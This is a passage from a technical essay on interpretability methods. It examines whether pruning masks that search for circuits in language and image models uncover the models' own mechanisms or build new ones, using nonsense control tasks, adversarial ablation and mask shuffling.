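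These are better evidence of building than the nonsense task, because the masked network relies on something the node did not compute before. However, the full model must represent the gender of the first name somewhere to answer correctly, so the mask may have built only a new route to existing information. Drori presents a few examples and doesn't report how common such changes are.

The new routes matter when the inputs change. Drori trained masks for the simplified Mary-and-John task only on prompts with one male and one female name. Two rules fit such prompts equally well: use the pronoun that matches the first name, or use the opposite of the pronoun that matches the second name. They disagree on "when leo went to the shop, samuel urged", where the second rule gives "her". The full model was right on 89% of the mixed-gender prompts and 81% of the same-gender prompts, so it can't have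 relied mainly on the second rule.

Drori ran the search 100 times with different random starts and data orders, and 77 runs reached a low enough loss on the mixed prompts. On same-gender prompts, many of these 77 circuits gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero, as we would expect if they followed the second rule. Drori shows the distribution as a histogram but doesn't give the exact share. All 100 runs used the same tuned settings, so other settings might have produced fewer failures.

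Success on a control task doesn't prove that the mask built any particular circuit. As one commenter on the post pointed out, searching through enough randomly shaped pieces of metal will turn up a usable screw, but this doesn't prove that looking at a screw tells us nothing about its purpose. Still, a search keeps a circuit because it performs the task, so the circuit's performance can't also be the evidence that the model used it. Researchers need a separate test, such as the comparison of activations or the prediction about long lists.

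### How removing nodes can add a function

The mask adds no weights to the model, so any new behaviour must come from what it removes. Suppose four nodes add 0.9, −0.7, 0.4 and −0.6 to the score of "is" after a male name. These contributions sum to zero, so removing all four nodes leaves the score unchanged. Removing only the two negative ones raises it by 1.3. Choosing which nodes to remove is therefore a subset-sum problem, like those in the proofs about random weights.

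A commenter who works on splitting models into simpler parts has seen similar effects, and writes that in a very large graph one can get almost any result with very few nodes by removing important nodes whose effects cancel in just the right way. Gao and colleagues argue that setting removed nodes to their average activations is safe enough, because unusual activations should hurt performance far more often than they help. That is reasonable for nodes chosen at random, but a learned mask is optimized to find the rare combinations that help.

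Drori found another source of new behaviour in the normalisation layers. Before the final output, the model divides the residual stream by its root mean square, which magnifies a small stream. Suppose the stream is (3, 4, 0, 0) and its first coordinate raises the score of the right word. The root mean square is 2.5, so the first coordinate becomes 3/2.5 = 1.2. If the mask removes nine-tenths of both contributions, the stream is (0.3, 0.4, 0, 0) and its root mean square is 0.25. The first coordinate still becomes 0.3/0.25 = 1.2, so a circuit with a tenth of the signal has the same effect on the output.

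To prevent this, Drori recorded the scales in the full model and used them in the masked one. In the example, the first coordinate would then be only 0.12. With this change, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. In the widest model used for this comparison, they also generalised better to same-gender prompts. In a narrower model they generalised worse, which surprised Drori. Rescaling therefore explains why the circuits can be so small, but not all of their failures.

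After their pruning search, Gao and colleagues fit a scale and a shift for the final scores, though they are unsure whether this is principled. This adds far fewer fitted numbers than fitting ablation constants does, but the scale can magnify a weak signal in much the same way.

The ablation value also matters. Drori replaced removed nodes with zeros because this usually gave much smaller circuits than averages did, but later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. With averages, the circuit for the pronoun task had about 100 nodes, surprisingly many for such a simple task, and its mask took about seven times as many bits to describe as the one with zeros. If the mask with averages is more faithful, a shorter mask is not always safer. Another commenter had generally found smaller circuits with averages, so the effect seems to depend on the model.

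Gao and colleagues found that replacement values from a paired prompt made good scores easier to reach but left gaps in the circuits. In one task, both prompts in a pair contain the same variable name, so the replacement values already supply it, and the search can leave out the part of the circuit that copies the name.

### Letting an adversary choose what to remove

The commenter who described cancellation suggests a stricter test. The researcher picks the nodes to keep, and an adversary, which is another search by gradient, chooses which of the other nodes to remove to make the loss as high as possible. A circuit that depends on removing exactly the right combination of nodes will fail the test.

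In the five-neuron network, the mask that keeps neurons 2 and 4 produces an output of 1 when exactly one input is on, but only if neurons 3 and 5 are absent. An adversary can leave those two in place, which returns the output to 0 and reveals that the mask built the circuit.

The test also rejects the mask that keeps only neuron 1, although this mask isolates what the full network computes. Neurons 2 and 3 cancel each other, so removing both is harmless, but an adversary can remove neuron 3 alone, which makes the output wrong when a is on and b is off. To pass, a circuit would have to include cancelling pairs that contribute nothing together. The commenter also notes that an adversary can break a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise, and limits this by making the adversary choose one set of removals for a whole batch of examples. The neuron 1 circuit still fails under this restriction,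 because removing neuron 3 alone is enough to break it.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) uses an adversary to find the parts themselves. The paper applies a method from Goodfire, an interpretability company, to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, called subcomponents, plus a small remainder. For each token, a second network gives every subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1, and the method multiplies the subcomponent by a number between g and 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 therefore always stays at full strength, while one with importance 0 can take any strength from 0 to 1.

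The output should stay close to the full model's for every permitted combination of removals. Checking them all is impossible, so Braun and colleagues draw some combinations at random and find others by gradient ascent on the error. They explain that removing all the unimportant parts at once tests only one combination. If two subcomponents can be removed together but not separately, the method should count both as important.

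In the five-neuron network, this would make neurons 2 and 3 important when only a is on, and unimportant when both inputs are on, because they then output 0 anyway. Importance that varies with the input therefore handles cancelling pairs better than one fixed mask. But it also involves many more free choices, since the subcomponents and the second network are both fitted. The adversary has to constrain all these choices, and how well it can do so is limited by how well gradient ascent finds the worst combinations.

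Researchers could run the same test on ordinary circuit masks without any new decomposition. Drori's nonsense circuit would probably fail, because an adversary could restore the nodes that produce "he" and "she". Yu and colleagues' combined circuits passed a much milder version of the test, since they mostly still worked when units from a second mask were restored.

### Nonsense labels in an image classifier

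*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) includes a similar control for images. It uses masks to look for class circuits in DeiT-III, a transformer that classifies photographs. A class circuit should reproduce the model's decisions about whether each picture belongs to one class. The masks cover 74,160 nodes, most of which are single coordinates or neurons, as in Gao and colleagues' work, but each head's query, key and value count as one node each.

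The masks Zhang trained on labels could also learn false labels. In a swap control, the masked network had to label pictures of an unrelated class as a chosen class. The circuits did this with 92.9% accuracy on new pictures and kept 19.0% of the nodes. Such a mask takes about 52,000 bits to describe. As in Drori's task, the network could already recognise the unrelated class, so the mask had to redirect an existing distinction to a new output.

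With completely random labels, the circuits scored 52.5% on new pictures, which is close to chance. No method can predict random labels for pictures it hasn't seen, so this score doesn't show that the masks were unable to build anything. The score on the training pictures is needed to tell whether the masks had memorised them. According to the proofs about neuron masks, this is possible in a wide enough layer.

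Zhang took two precautions against circuits built by the mask. First, Zhang trained masks on the model's own decisions instead of the labels. Label-trained circuits in one heavily pruned version of the model had separated their classes with 90.4% accuracy, while the model itself reached only 82.6%. Second, Zhang froze the scales of the normalisation layers so that they could not magnify weak signals. Label-trained circuits in the original model then lost 22.6 points of accuracy, so they had depended heavily on magnification.

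Training the mask on the model's own decisions removes the reward for correcting the model's mistakes, but it can't always distinguish between rules. On Drori's mixed prompts, both rules give the same answers, and the full model mostly gives them too. The search would need prompts on which the rules give different answers.

Zhang also tested the circuits outside the masked network. Zhang first removed 70% of DeiT-III's weights without retraining, which made the model much worse at some classes, then restored some of the removed weights for one class at a time. Restoring weights inside the class's own circuit undid 93% of the damage, measured by the drop in the log-probability of the right class. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or from random nodes undid at most 42%. For American alligators, removing the weights had cut accuracy from 92% to 48%, and restoring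 the circuit's weights brought it back to 92%.

The full network therefore depends on the weights in these circuits, which would be surprising if the masks had built them from weights the network wasn't using for the task. The test doesn't show that a circuit processes the picture the same way the full network does. Its advantage is that the masks weren't trained to pass it, whereas DiscoGP's search explicitly rewards circuits whose removal harms performance.

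### Shuffling the mask

We can check whether the fine detail of a mask matters before asking what it has built. In *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) studied four methods that choose which weights to remove before training. They randomly shuffled the positions of the removed weights within each layer, then trained the networks as usual. Accuracy stayed the same or improved. When they shuffled masks that removed the smallest weights after training, accuracy fell.

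For the four early methods, almost all the bits in the mask were therefore irrelevant. Specifying which half of a layer's million weights to keep takes nearly a million bits, but specifying how many to keep takes only 20. However, a network can adapt to new positions only if it trains after masking. Results can also differ between networks. *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports shuffling masks within each layer of networks that learn a probability distribution for each weight. In two larger image classifiers, the shuffled masks gave accuracy close to that of the original masks, while the exact positions seemed to matter more in smaller classifiers.

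Zhang applied the test to frozen networks by shuffling each class circuit among nodes of the same type in the same block. The learned circuits agreed with their models on about 90% of the pictures and the shuffled ones on at most 67.9%, so the exact choice of nodes mattered. We should expect this result whether the mask found a mechanism or built one, because both depend on particular nodes. A shuffled mask that still worked would be more informative, because it would show that the search had not identified a specific mechanism.

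Some of the detail is still arbitrary. When two searches used the pictures in the same order, only 65% of the nodes found by either search were in both circuits. If the circuits were the same size, about 79% of the nodes in each also appeared in the other. Yu and colleagues' comparison of different tasks lacks this kind of baseline, although Zhang's masks are over nodes, so we can't use these figures to predict the overlap for edges or weights.

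### Do coarser masks pass?

Nobody seems to have published a nonsense-task test for masks over whole heads or edges, or run the same test at several granularities. Mallya and colleagues in effect showed that weight masks can build a new ability, since their masks made an ImageNet classifier recognise painters. Drori's and Zhang's results raise the same concern for roughly neuron-sized nodes.

A head mask can change a model's behaviour with very few bits. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang and colleagues (2022) worked out by hand the circuit of 26 heads for the Mary-and-John task. Three of the heads attend to the right name and raise its score, while two others attend to it and lower its score. Wang and colleagues included both kinds because both are part of the model's mechanism. If the first three together add 5 points to the right name's lead and the other two together subtract 2,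 the full model's lead is 3 points. A mask that removes the two suppressing heads would raise it to 5.

A circuit that outperforms the model is less faithful for that reason. Specifying two of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads takes only 13.3 bits, so a mask with few available bits can still produce such a circuit.

A control task for head masks could use the same heads by searching for a circuit that continues "Mary gave the apple to" with "Mary". A mask might achieve this by keeping the two suppressing heads and removing those that raise the right name. Wang and colleagues also found eight backup heads that take over when the main three are missing, so the mask might have to remove 11 heads, which would take about 53 bits to specify. Success would show that a head mask can reverse a model's answer, but the mask would do this by exposing heads that already suppress that answer. To test whether a mask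 can build a circuit, the control task would need an output that none of the heads favours, such as Drori's "is" and "when".
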